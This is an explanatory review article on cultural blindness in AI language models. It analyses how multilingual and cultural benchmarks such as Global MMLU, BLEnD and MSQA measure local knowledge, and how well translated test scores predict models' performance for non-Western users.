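# Cultural blindness in general-purpose AI models and how to test for it

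## What cultural blindness is and how it could arise

A general-purpose AI model is one that its developer sells or releases for many tasks and countries at once, so a clinic in northern Nigeria gets the same model as a law firm in Chicago. Most such models are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Cultural blindness is a type of error in which a model answers as if one society's facts, norms, resources or problems held for another, without signalling that the two might differ. Researchers mostly worry about answers that apply the conditions of a dominant market to somewhere else. A dominant market is a country or region whose data, customers and tests have the most influence on how developers build a model. The usual examples are the United States and Western Europe.

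Concern about cultural blindness predates the current chatbots. In *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) gave the name "cultural incongruencies" to the breakdowns that occur when assumptions built into a system conflict with its users' norms. They argued that culture matters during development, through the training data and the developers' own norms, and during use, because people judge by local expectations whether a system has done its job. They listed five harms. A virtual assistant that fails on a dialect creates a cultural barrier. A system can impose its developers' categories on people who group things differently. Safety gaps arise when a safeguard depends on local habits, as when a city with different rules for crossing the road installs a pedestrian detector trained on Western streets. A text generator may violate local values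 by mixing sacred words with profane ones. Erasure occurs when a system leaves out a people's knowledge and history or reduces them to caricature, like an image generator that draws a mosque whenever someone asks it to symbolise Islam.

These examples illustrate the harms, but the paper does not measure how often they occur. The list sorts cases by how people are harmed. Because different faults can cause the same harm, finding the causes requires sorting cases by what went wrong in the answer.

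### Four failures

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic types to an AI model, "Child, three years old, fever for two days. What should I do?" Malaria is common in the district, the clinic has no doctor, and the national guideline's first-choice drug ran out last week. The nurse mentions none of this because anyone working nearby would know it.

The model may lack the local knowledge. If someone asks it which malaria drug the national guideline recommends for a small child, it names one that the country abandoned years ago. A direct question, meaning a test item that asks openly about a local fact or norm, is enough to reveal this gap.

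A model may also have the knowledge but not use it. It names the right drug when asked directly, but its reply to the nurse's message is to give acetaminophen and phone the paediatrician if the fever lasts another day, with no mention of malaria. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct there. They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, make the same distinction between what a model can retrieve and what it supplies by default. For example, a model that knows Indonesia's drinking age may still give the American one to an Indonesian who asks in Indonesian.

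A third failure is to apply another society's values. Suppose the mother will not agree to an injection until the child's grandmother has been consulted, and the nurse asks how to handle it. The model replies that the decision is the mother's alone and suggests phrases for keeping relatives out of it. Every medical fact in the reply may be right. It is harder to settle whether the advice is wrong than whether a drug name is wrong, since two nurses at the same clinic might disagree about the advice. Still, the assumption that one parent decides is not neutral. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) describes workshops with citizens and health professionals across Latin America that led to a design framework in which the family makes the decision.

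Finally, the model may solve the wrong problem. It may raise malaria, name the right drug and dose, and use an appropriate tone, but the clinic has none of that drug in stock. The nurse needed a second choice from the drugs available, or the signs that justify sending a sick child on a long journey to hospital. A useful answer would have covered these or asked what the clinic had. A direct question cannot reveal this failure, because asking about missing stock tells the model what the problem is. Revealing it requires an embedded test, an ordinary request that contains a local problem the user does not mention.

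Existing terms partly cover these failures. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) distinguish cultural awareness (accurate information), sensitivity (respectful framing) and competence (adapting as a conversation brings new cues). The first failure matches a lack of awareness, and the third overlaps with a lack of sensitivity. Unused knowledge has no clear place in the scheme. The paper's worked example is a prompt that begins by saying the user is from Japan. This stated context tells the model which society the answer is for, which removes the difficulty posed by the nurse's message.

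*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) examines 20 papers from that year and concludes that the literature fails to define cultural bias properly or to identify the people it affects. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Bhandari's own summaries credit several of the papers with naming an affected group, but the criticism about definitions is fair.

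### Culture, language and country

Culture is hard to define. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in a computing magazine, defines it as the ideas, customs and social behaviour that make up a way of life, and follows the critic Raymond Williams in speaking of cultures in the plural, within nations as well as between them. Few people who test models offer such a definition. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined the word. Researchers instead choose a proxy, something they can count that stands in for culture. The two most common were region (37 of 90 papers) and language (35 of 90).

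Language is the weaker of the two for the nurse's purposes. Bui and colleagues point out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca. French is an official language in 29 countries. A nurse in Nigeria may well write in English, which gives no hint of where the clinic is. Fluency also doesn't bring local knowledge. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and concludes that command of many languages is necessary for cultural competence but not sufficient.

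An identical answer in two languages shows cultural blindness only when the right answer depends on the place. Some people argue that a medical answer should never change with the language, and they treat a Hindi answer that differs from the English one as a safety problem because wrong medical information can kill. They are plainly right about some questions, since a drug acts on the body in the same way everywhere. But screening guidelines differ from country to country, and Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question. They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers in general should change with the language. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers, while medical staff and language-technology researchers were split.

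Researchers disagree about how well country works as a proxy for culture when culture is measured by values. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used a standard questionnaire framework for cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Borders often have little to do with shared customs. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, defend the use of country. They averaged individual answers to the World Values Survey by town and region, and found that nations then accounted for most of the variation, while ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings added almost nothing.

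The two results are compatible. Suppose country accounts for 0.2 of the variance in individual answers and purely personal differences account for the other 0.8. Averaging the answers of 100 people in each town divides the personal part by 100, to 0.008, so country now accounts for 0.2 out of 0.208, or 96%. The true share would be lower, because differences within a country are partly local and averaging within a town doesn't remove those. But the arithmetic shows how country can explain little of the variation between individuals and most of the variation between town averages. A model answers one person at a time, so the individual-level result is the relevant one for guessing that person's values, and it suggests that country is a poor guide.

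Studies still use country as a proxy for culture largely because it is convenient. Institutions, schooling and economic statistics mostly follow national borders, and Taras and colleagues note that ready-made national scores for cultural values gave researchers a cheap option. Nationality and surveys also let a benchmark cover many societies at once, according to Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, who found nationality used as a proxy in 36% of 57 papers. Precedent is another reason. *InsideOut* (2025), a study of bias in generated interview scripts, defends its use of countries by citing earlier studies that did the same. *CultureMINE* (2026) warns that a proxy can make a culture look fixed and uniform. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, criticise one benchmark for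 putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They would keep the nation as one layer among several.

Using country to stand in for culture seems the right compromise, though how well it works depends on the failure being tested. Country is a good proxy when testing whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it, because national authorities set most treatment guidelines, emergency numbers and drinking ages. It is a rough guide to values, and it is far too coarse for the empty-shelf case, because stock differs from clinic to clinic.

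### How developers build and choose a model

Developers build a large language model in stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by having it predict the next word or part of a word and adjusting it after each error. The resulting base model continues text fluently, and what it has learned about the world depends on what people happened to write down.

The next stage is tuning, or post-training. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers to requests, which is called instruction tuning. They also have people compare answers and pick the better one, then adjust the model to produce more of what these raters prefer. The ratings shape the model's tone, how cautious it is and what it treats as helpful. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, developers increasingly use this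 stage to improve models' abilities.

Throughout this process, developers need scores to choose between versions of a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is among the best known. Companies use benchmarks both to make internal decisions and to advertise their models. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it reported tests in software engineering, science, healthcare and other fields, and said the model had set new records on several outside benchmarks.

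Test-makers can cover other languages by writing a native benchmark in the language and society they want to measure, or by translating an existing test. Translation is cheaper, but it keeps the original answers. Bui and colleagues cite two medical benchmarks that extend a Spanish licensing exam into four languages and treat the Spanish physicians' answers as correct in all of them. If the medical guideline differs in another country, a model that follows the local one is marked wrong.

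This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A high mark on a translated licensing exam is good evidence that a model can pass that exam, but weaker evidence that it knows another country's guidelines, and weaker still that it would give the nurse advice she could act on. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that people who treat a knowledge score as proof of broader cultural competence will overestimate how ready a model is for use.

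### Four possible causes and what each predicts

Each stage offers a place for cultural blindness to get in.

The most familiar possible cause is missing text. According to Daniel Gerszon Mahler in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and little presence online. Some knowledge, such as the routines of a rural clinic, may not be written down in any language. If missing text is the main cause, models should give wrong answers to direct questions about the societies with the least text. Naming the country should help little, since the model has no relevant knowledge to retrieve.

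Cultural blindness could also come from a default to the dominant market, even when the model has learned the local facts. The training data would contain so much more text about the United States that a question that doesn't name a country gets an American answer. If this is the cause, answers should improve when the prompt states the country. A clean test would add only the country and keep the prompt in the same language.

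Narrow human feedback would have its effect during tuning. Raters' backgrounds affect their comparisons, yet developers often treat raters as interchangeable, as Prabhakaran and colleagues observed. If a few societies supply most of the raters or write their instructions, the tuned model should express the same values in every language. One-sided training text could also produce that pattern. To tell the two causes apart, researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version. If feedback is responsible, the values should become more uniform across languages after tuning.

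The last possible cause is selection by benchmarks. For example, one version of a model might score 90 on a widely reported exam and 60 on a test of advice for rural clinics, while another scores 91 and 55. A developer who runs only the exam keeps the second version. After many such choices, local performance should lag as exam scores rise, even if nobody decided to neglect rural clinics.

| Possible cause | Prediction | A result that would count against it |
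|---|---|---|
| Missing text | Wrong answers to direct questions about the society | Correct answers to those questions |
| Default to the dominant market | Better answers once the prompt states the country | No improvement when the country is stated |
| Narrow human feedback | The same values in every language | Values that vary with language as much after tuning as before |
| Selection by benchmarks | Local performance lags as headline scores rise | Local and headline scores that rise together |

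The benchmark prediction is the hardest to test because it concerns change over time, so someone has to run the same local test on successive models. The gap between headline and local scores can also shrink because the headline score is close to its maximum, even if selection has not changed. A lag in local scores would not be conclusive either, because developers could cause one by adding mostly English text to each new model, without looking at a benchmark.

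The causes can also combine, and at least two could explain why a model overlooks the nurse's empty shelf. Exam questions usually supply all the necessary facts and assume the drug is available, so choosing a model on exam scores doesn't reward asking about stock. But nurses seldom publish what they did when the medicine ran out, so missing training text is an equally plausible cause. One check is to run the request twice, first as the nurse wrote it and then with a line saying that the drug is out of stock. If the model handles only the second version well, it had the medical knowledge but didn't consider whether the drug was available until prompted.

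## What widely used benchmarks contain and what their scores predict

Critics of AI benchmarks often treat three claims as one. The mildest is that the questions favour dominant markets. A stronger claim is that a high score is poor evidence that a model works well for people elsewhere. The strongest is that developers make models worse for other societies by optimising for these tests. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A test with only American questions would still predict performance in Kenya if the models that answer questions about America best also answer questions about Kenya best. A test that didn't predict performance in Kenya would do no harm there unless developers sacrificed performance there to score well on it.

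A benchmark with skewed content can rank the wrong model first. Suppose only 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concern society B.

| | Other 960 questions | 40 questions about B | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 864 (90.0%) | 16 (40.0%) | 880 (88.0%) |
| Model Y | 840 (87.5%) | 36 (90.0%) | 876 (87.6%) |

Model X ranks first despite failing the questions about B, because its lead of 24 questions on everything else outweighs its deficit of 20 on B. Anyone who reads only the total will choose it. The ranking also depends on how many questions the test-makers happened to write about B. If each model kept its accuracy on each kind of question, Y would move ahead once questions about B made up 5% of the test instead of 4%. The example matters only if real models resemble X, strong in general and weak on one society, and inspecting the questions can't show whether they do.

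### What the questions are about

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is one of the tests that developers most often translate to compare models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of it requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. For the study, 200 professional and community annotators reviewed the English originals of 2,850 questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three people read each question and tagged it with any of these three kinds of knowledge that a correct answer required. The paper classes a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers chose the same tag.

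By this rule, 792 of the questions, or 28%, are culturally sensitive. Among those that need geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). These make up about one in six of all the questions in the sample. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the cultural tags, and 73.9% of the Western questions are about the United States. African cultures account for 1.1% of the tags, or fewer than ten questions, which is a much smaller share of the sample than Society B's 40 questions in 1,000.

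Sensitive questions make up 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. Every sampled question in Moral Scenarios is sensitive, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. No sampled question in clinical knowledge is labeled sensitive, but the labels may have missed some. A question about the first-choice treatment for an illness can look universal to a reviewer who knows only one country's guideline, even if the right answer would differ in another country. The labels may also overcount in some subjects. More than 80% of the philosophy questions count as sensitive, although universities in many countries teach the same philosophers.

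None of this seriously weakens the finding that MMLU's local content is mostly American. But 72% of the questions require no local knowledge, so a model could score well by being good at chemistry and algebra. The finding therefore does not show that leading models "excel primarily by learning Western-centric concepts", as Singh and colleagues write in the 2025 conference version of the work.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 2,024 benchmark papers from 2021 to 2024. It excluded tests that were only in English, but English was still the most common language. Most of the benchmarks (61.4%) used text originally written in the language rather than a translation, so translated versions of MMLU are not typical of the field. Institutions in China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks.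 News supplied 17% of the material, while health supplied 4.5% and law 3.8%.

The tests are also skewed toward tasks such as picking a label or an answer. About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with such tasks, and fewer than a quarter dealt only with tasks that require a model to write something. Yet when Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, writing was the largest category in every language, at 30% to 45%. They read this as a sign that people everywhere want similar things from a model. That may be true of broad categories such as "writing" or "programming", but these would hide any difference between a letter to a landlord in Berlin and one to a village head.

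### Whether local questions change the rankings

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the skew affects model rankings. In each of 42 languages, they ranked 14 models on the full sample, then on the 792 sensitive questions and on the 2,058 others. Compared with the full-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving 7.3 places in total, while 3.4 models changed rank on the others, moving 3.7 places. They conclude that relying on translated MMLU distorts rankings and that developers should publish separate scores for the two sets of questions.

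Some of that difference comes from the set-up. The other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive set is smaller and therefore noisier. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points on the 792 sensitive questions and 1.1 on the 2,058 others. Humanities questions also make up 56% of the sensitive set but only 10% of the other, so a model that is better at history than at mathematics will rank higher on the sensitive set for reasons that have little to do with place. Singh and colleagues built a balanced version with 200 questions of each kind and report that rankings still moved more on the sensitive ones. But with 200 questions the standard error is about 3.5 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

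Across languages, the larger open models scored higher on the sensitive questions (66.8%) than on the others (61.6%). This difference isn't evidence of cultural competence, because most of the sensitive questions are still about the United States after translation.

### What a headline score predicts

Wu and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of 30 models with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They measured how closely the rankings matched in five languages, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Chinese, CMMLU, a native benchmark of questions from Chinese exams, correlated with the votes at 0.682, compared with 0.473 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.487 for the Global MMLU translation.

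People usually cite this figure for native tests, but it comes from one test in one language, which is weak support for a general rule. With 30 models, the plausible range is roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the native test and 0.1 to 0.7 for the machine-translated one, so chance could account for part of the gap. Translation can't be the whole problem, because a translated science test (0.818) and a translated mathematics test (0.855) both matched Chinese users' votes better than the native exam did. Arena votes also don't measure local fit. Wu and colleagues note that people use the site mainly for research, and a voter may reward a fluent answer without checking whether it suits local conditions.

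Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which further complicates any comparison of this kind. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on twelve current benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge to coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and newer models tended to score higher on it. None of the twelve benchmarks is about culture, so the result leaves open whether local knowledge follows the same factor, but it does show that scores on two tests can easily agree even when the tests measure different things.

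A translated exam can correlate strongly with a native test without capturing local knowledge. Suppose each correlates at 0.9 with general strength and they have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The translated exam would add nothing to what any other measure of general strength provides, so it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two equally strong models. To find out whether a translated score is informative about a society, researchers have to hold general strength constant.

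### Testing translated benchmarks against native ones

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) did this for Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The study used 29 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) with 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters. Each model answered machine-translated MMLU questions and then native questions in the same language. Two of the seven native sets, one Estonian and one Lithuanian, come from INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions from many countries.

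They first compared how the translated and native tests ranked the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. With 29 models, there are 406 pairs. Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, where the two tests disagreed about roughly 22 pairs. It was lowest, at 0.51, for a set of questions about Swedish people and events, where they disagreed about roughly 100.

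The next step dealt with general strength. For each native test, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two regressions, one nested inside the other:

- Baseline: native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score
- Extended: native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from Belebele, a comprehension test in the same language, so it reflects command of the language more than knowledge of the country. If translated MMLU measures only general strength and language skill, adding it to the baseline equation, which uses model size and reading score, should barely improve the fit. But for the Swedish exams, adding it raised the explained share of the variation in native scores between models from 85.6% to 98.4%. For the facts about Sweden, the share rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, an increase that chance could easily produce (p = 0.242).

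The raw increases are hard to compare because some baselines left little variation unexplained. The share of that remaining variation explained by the translated score is more informative, and can be calculated by squaring the study's partial correlations.

| Native test | Rank agreement | Explained by size and reading | Share of the rest explained by translated MMLU | Evidence that translated MMLU adds information |
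|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 86% | 89% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 95% | 53% | Robust |
| Lithuanian questions from INCLUDE | 0.87 | 89% | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 93% | 62% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 95% | 18% | Marginal |
| Estonian questions from INCLUDE | 0.72 | 82% | 32% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 35% | 5% | None |

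Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust only if it held when they resampled the models and when they removed each of 17 model families in turn. They also added each model's English MMLU score to the baseline, to check whether the translated score merely reflected familiarity with MMLU's material. The broad pattern held, although there was then a weak positive signal for the facts about Sweden.

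The Danish row shows why it is worth controlling for model size and reading. The rank agreement is 0.82, but most of it comes from the models' general ability. With those controls, the translated score explains only 18% of the remaining variation, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models are excluded.

The same row is also evidence that general ability is related to local knowledge. About 95% of the Danish questions are culturally sensitive, yet model size and reading alone predict nearly all the variation in scores, and across a wide range of models, the stronger ones know more about Denmark.

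Thellmann and colleagues think translated MMLU failed to predict scores on the facts about Sweden because it works as a substitute for a native test when their subjects overlap, as they do for school and licensing exams. This is plausible, though the Norwegian quiz doesn't fit the explanation neatly, since 86% of its questions are culturally sensitive and the translated score still predicts it well. The Swedish facts are also the only questions in the study that require a model to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, so local content and open-ended answering may each be partly responsible, and the study can't separate their effects.

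The result is also weak evidence about poorer countries. All five societies are European and have plenty of digital text for their size, and prediction could be considerably worse for Hausa or Quechua. Even in Sweden, high overall agreement is less useful to a buyer than it sounds, because few people choose between a model with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 123 billion. The same five models led on the Swedish exams and the translated test, but only one model was in the top three on both.

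Rankings also don't show how well any model performs. A translated exam could rank the models perfectly even if all of them gave the nurse bad advice, some worse than others, and were unfit for the clinic. The native tests here consist of direct questions, so a correlation, high or low, doesn't show whether a model would notice an empty shelf.

### The clash over sensitive questions

One result in *Gold vs. Translation* seems to contradict the warning about distorted rankings that Singh and colleagues gave in Global MMLU. Thellmann and colleagues used the Global MMLU labels to divide translated MMLU into culturally sensitive and other questions, then drew an equal number from each group, 741 in most languages. Model rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.91 to 0.94.

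The two studies disagree less than their wording suggests. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and 7.3 places of total movement means that between four and seven of those pairs changed order, which gives a rank agreement of roughly 0.84 to 0.92. Singh and colleagues compared the sensitive questions with a full set that contained them, which raises agreement, but their sensitive set was smaller, which adds noise and lowers it. Their models were probably also harder to rank, because they chose ones known for multilingual ability, whereas Thellmann and colleagues included very small models that finish near the bottom of almost any test.

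On balance, culturally sensitive questions in MMLU seem to change the order of models with similar scores but not the broad ranking. Those questions are mostly about the United States, so the stable ranking shows that models that are good at science also tend to know American history. It doesn't show how well they know other countries, such as Estonia. When Thellmann and colleagues used questions written for a particular country, agreement varied much more widely.

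### Language skill and local knowledge

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (April 2026), Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge had models translate an English passage into another language and back. An AI model acting as judge then compared the result with the original, deducting one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A passage passed if it scored 80 or more.

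To keep general strength from driving the results, Skorobogat and colleagues compared only models of the same tier. They tested three large open models, each in one variant that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Pass rates on round-trip translation correlated at 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Scores on a translated mathematics competition correlated with those ratings at −0.09, and scores on INCLUDE at −0.26. The reasoning variants did far better on these last two benchmarks, but users often rated them no higher.

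Those numbers rest on six data points from three underlying models. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by only one swap between neighbours, and a few more swaps would change the result. The negative figure for INCLUDE is compatible with no relationship. Still, like Wu and colleagues' findings for MMLU, the result suggests that a score on a multilingual knowledge test is weak evidence of which model people will prefer to use in their own language.

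Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that current multilingual benchmarks measure reasoning and factual recall, not command of a language. When they inspected one model's errors on INCLUDE, more than 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in knowledge rather than from misreading the question. This is a convincing criticism of INCLUDE as a language test, but it tends to support using INCLUDE to measure local knowledge, since a test of local facts should produce factual errors. INCLUDE scores also correlated at 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder English test, which fits the Danish finding that general and local knowledge rise together.

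Round-trip translation has the opposite limitation, because a model can be fluent in a language without having local knowledge. The method does show that language skill remains uneven. On chains of widely used languages, the best model in the study passed 97.0% of the time. On two harder chains, one through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, it averaged 59.2%, and the runner-up averaged 32.0%. A clinic that works in one of the less common languages may therefore run into the model's weak language skills before any gaps in its local knowledge.

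### Whether optimising for benchmarks does harm

Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for translated MMLU risk fitting their models to its cultural biases. The worry is reasonable, but a weak correlation between headline and local scores would not confirm it. Suppose a developer chooses from many versions of a model and keeps one whose headline score is two standard deviations above average. If headline and local scores correlate at 0.5 among the versions, its local score should be about one standard deviation above average. If the correlation is zero, the choice should not affect the local score. The expected local score falls below average only if the correlation is negative. At −0.3, it would be about 0.6 standard deviations below.

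So the harmful case requires a trade-off among the versions a developer is choosing between, as with models X and Y. Correlations across 29 published models are a poor guide to whether such a trade-off exists, because the models' large differences in size hide any trade-off among a single company's candidates.

For more than a decade, researchers used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, to measure progress in object recognition. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 vision models to see whether that progress carried over to ordinary homes around the world. They used two collections of photographs of everyday objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions.

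Between the weakest and the best models, accuracy rose by about 63 percentage points on the harder variants of ImageNet that researchers use to check robustness, but by only 33.5 points on GeoDE and 18.9 on DollarStreet. On DollarStreet, the models improved almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones, and the accuracy gap between the two regions more than tripled.

The tripling needs careful interpretation because a very weak model gets few pictures right anywhere, so its gap in percentage points can't be large, and almost any improvement will widen it. Among more capable models the change was modest. On DollarStreet, an established family called ResNet had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best model trained on pictures with captions had a gap of 17.0. On GeoDE, accuracy in the two regions rose at similar rates, and progress on ImageNet did not predict any narrowing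 of the gap. Africa therefore fell further behind on DollarStreet but not clearly on GeoDE, and recognition of African photographs did not get worse on either as ImageNet scores improved.

Richards and colleagues then retrained only the final layer of one model on DollarStreet photographs. Its regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5 on photographs held out from the retraining. On GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. This suggests that much of the problem lay in the training data. Reliance on the benchmark may still have contributed, because a team that tracked only ImageNet scores would have had little reason to look for such photographs.

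*No Filter* (2024) provides evidence closer to an experiment. It compared vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, after training on English-only pairs and on pairs from many languages. Filtering the data to English raised scores on ImageNet and COCO, another standard image benchmark, but lowered accuracy on photographs from outside the West, with greater losses for poorer households. A developer who chose between the two training sets on ImageNet alone would therefore pick the one that serves most of the world less well. According to *No Filter*, English filtering had already become the preferred choice in the field.

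This shows that selection by benchmarks can do harm, at least for image models of that generation, but not how much of the blindness in current language models comes from such selection. Correlations between headline and local scores, strong or weak, do not show that optimisation for benchmarks is the cause, since missing training text or narrow feedback could produce the same pattern.

A direct test would start from one base model and produce many tuned versions. One team would choose among them by headline score alone, and another would also count local scores. Both would then run their chosen versions on local questions that neither team had seen. If the version chosen by headline score alone did worse than an average candidate, optimisation would have caused harm. If it did at least as well as an average candidate but worse than the other team's choice, those societies would have missed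 an improvement because of the benchmark. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Thellmann and colleagues ran such an experiment, so their results help show what benchmark scores predict but don't settle the causal claim.

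## What models know about a society and whether they use it

One bad answer to the nurse doesn't show whether the model never learned the national malaria guideline or learned it but didn't use it. Groups that used direct questions and embedded tests in 2025 and 2026 found both kinds of gap.

### Direct questions

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that extended BLEnD, a 2024 test of local knowledge. Native speakers wrote the original questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays, such as what time people in a region usually have dinner. For the competition, the organisers added 17 pairs of language and place. For each pair, at least five native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the region answered from their own experience, without search engines or chatbots.

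Most of the added questions are translations of the originals with the country's name changed, so only the answers are fully native. Native answers avoid the main fault of a translated licensing exam, but the test can still miss topics that the original question writers didn't think to ask about because they were writing about other countries.

Entrants answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Each multiple-choice question offers answers from four different places, and the correct one is the answer local people gave most often. For short-answer questions, the model writes a few words, and a program checks whether they match an answer local people gave. For comparison, the organisers ran GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, with a simple prompt. It averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers. The best entries reached 94.8% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers.

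The two formats didn't cover exactly the same languages, but that can't explain a gap of more than 30 points. Multiple choice is easier because a model only has to tell an Irish snack from a Japanese one. The short-answer scores are also too low. When one team had people regrade a system's Persian answers, they scored it 18 points higher than the grading program had, because Persian words take many forms and the program missed some of them. Everyday questions can also have reasonable answers that none of the local respondents gave.

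The organisers ran the short-answer test in English as well as in local languages, which helps to separate language skill from local knowledge.

| Place | GPT-4.1 in a local language | GPT-4.1 in English |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 80.8% (Mandarin), 76.6% (Malay), 65.2% (Tamil) | 85.2% |
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ireland | 41.0% (Irish) | 60.0% |
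| Sri Lanka | 38.6% (Tamil) | 47.4% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% |

GPT-4.1 gave many more correct answers about Ireland in English than in Irish, so much of its difficulty there seems to come from the language. Its score for Morocco is low in both languages, which suggests a gap in knowledge, though Moroccans may also have given more varied answers. Outside Singapore, the organisers tested 13 places in both English and a local language, and GPT-4.1 did better in the local language in eight of them, so switching to English would not help everywhere.

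These figures cover only the new questions. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and some entries had perfect scores on older parts of it, such as the China questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that developers had trained recent models on those questions. That seems likely, because a perfect score is hard to get by knowledge alone when the scoring program accepts only the answers that a few people happened to write down.

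Asking only for facts that have a single, unchanging answer reduces the scoring problem. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) does this with 1,064 questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local encyclopedias, archives, official sites and forums. Each model's score combines the share of all questions it got right with the share it got right among those it tried to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the 21 models with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the replies. It had limited room for favouritism because it only had to check whether a reply contained the reference answer, but a second judge would have made its lead more convincing.

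The combined score doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly and how often it declines to answer, which matters to users. GPT-5.5 got 55% of the questions right and 43% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got 40% right and 22% wrong, and gave no definite answer to the rest. Its combined score is lower, at 49.0, but a nurse who can look things up elsewhere might well prefer it because it gave about half as many wrong answers. Most models were also overconfident. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were usually right only 20% to 50% of the time.

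*MSQA* is also relevant to whether missing text causes cultural blindness. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Web search raised two models' scores by four or five points and did not change a third's. Poorly documented facts therefore seem to stay hard even when a model can search for them. But the test favors such facts by design. If one of three trial models answered a question correctly in more than three of five attempts, a reviewer rechecked the question and could revise or replace it. Residents might also miss some of the remaining questions.

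### Questions chosen because models failed them

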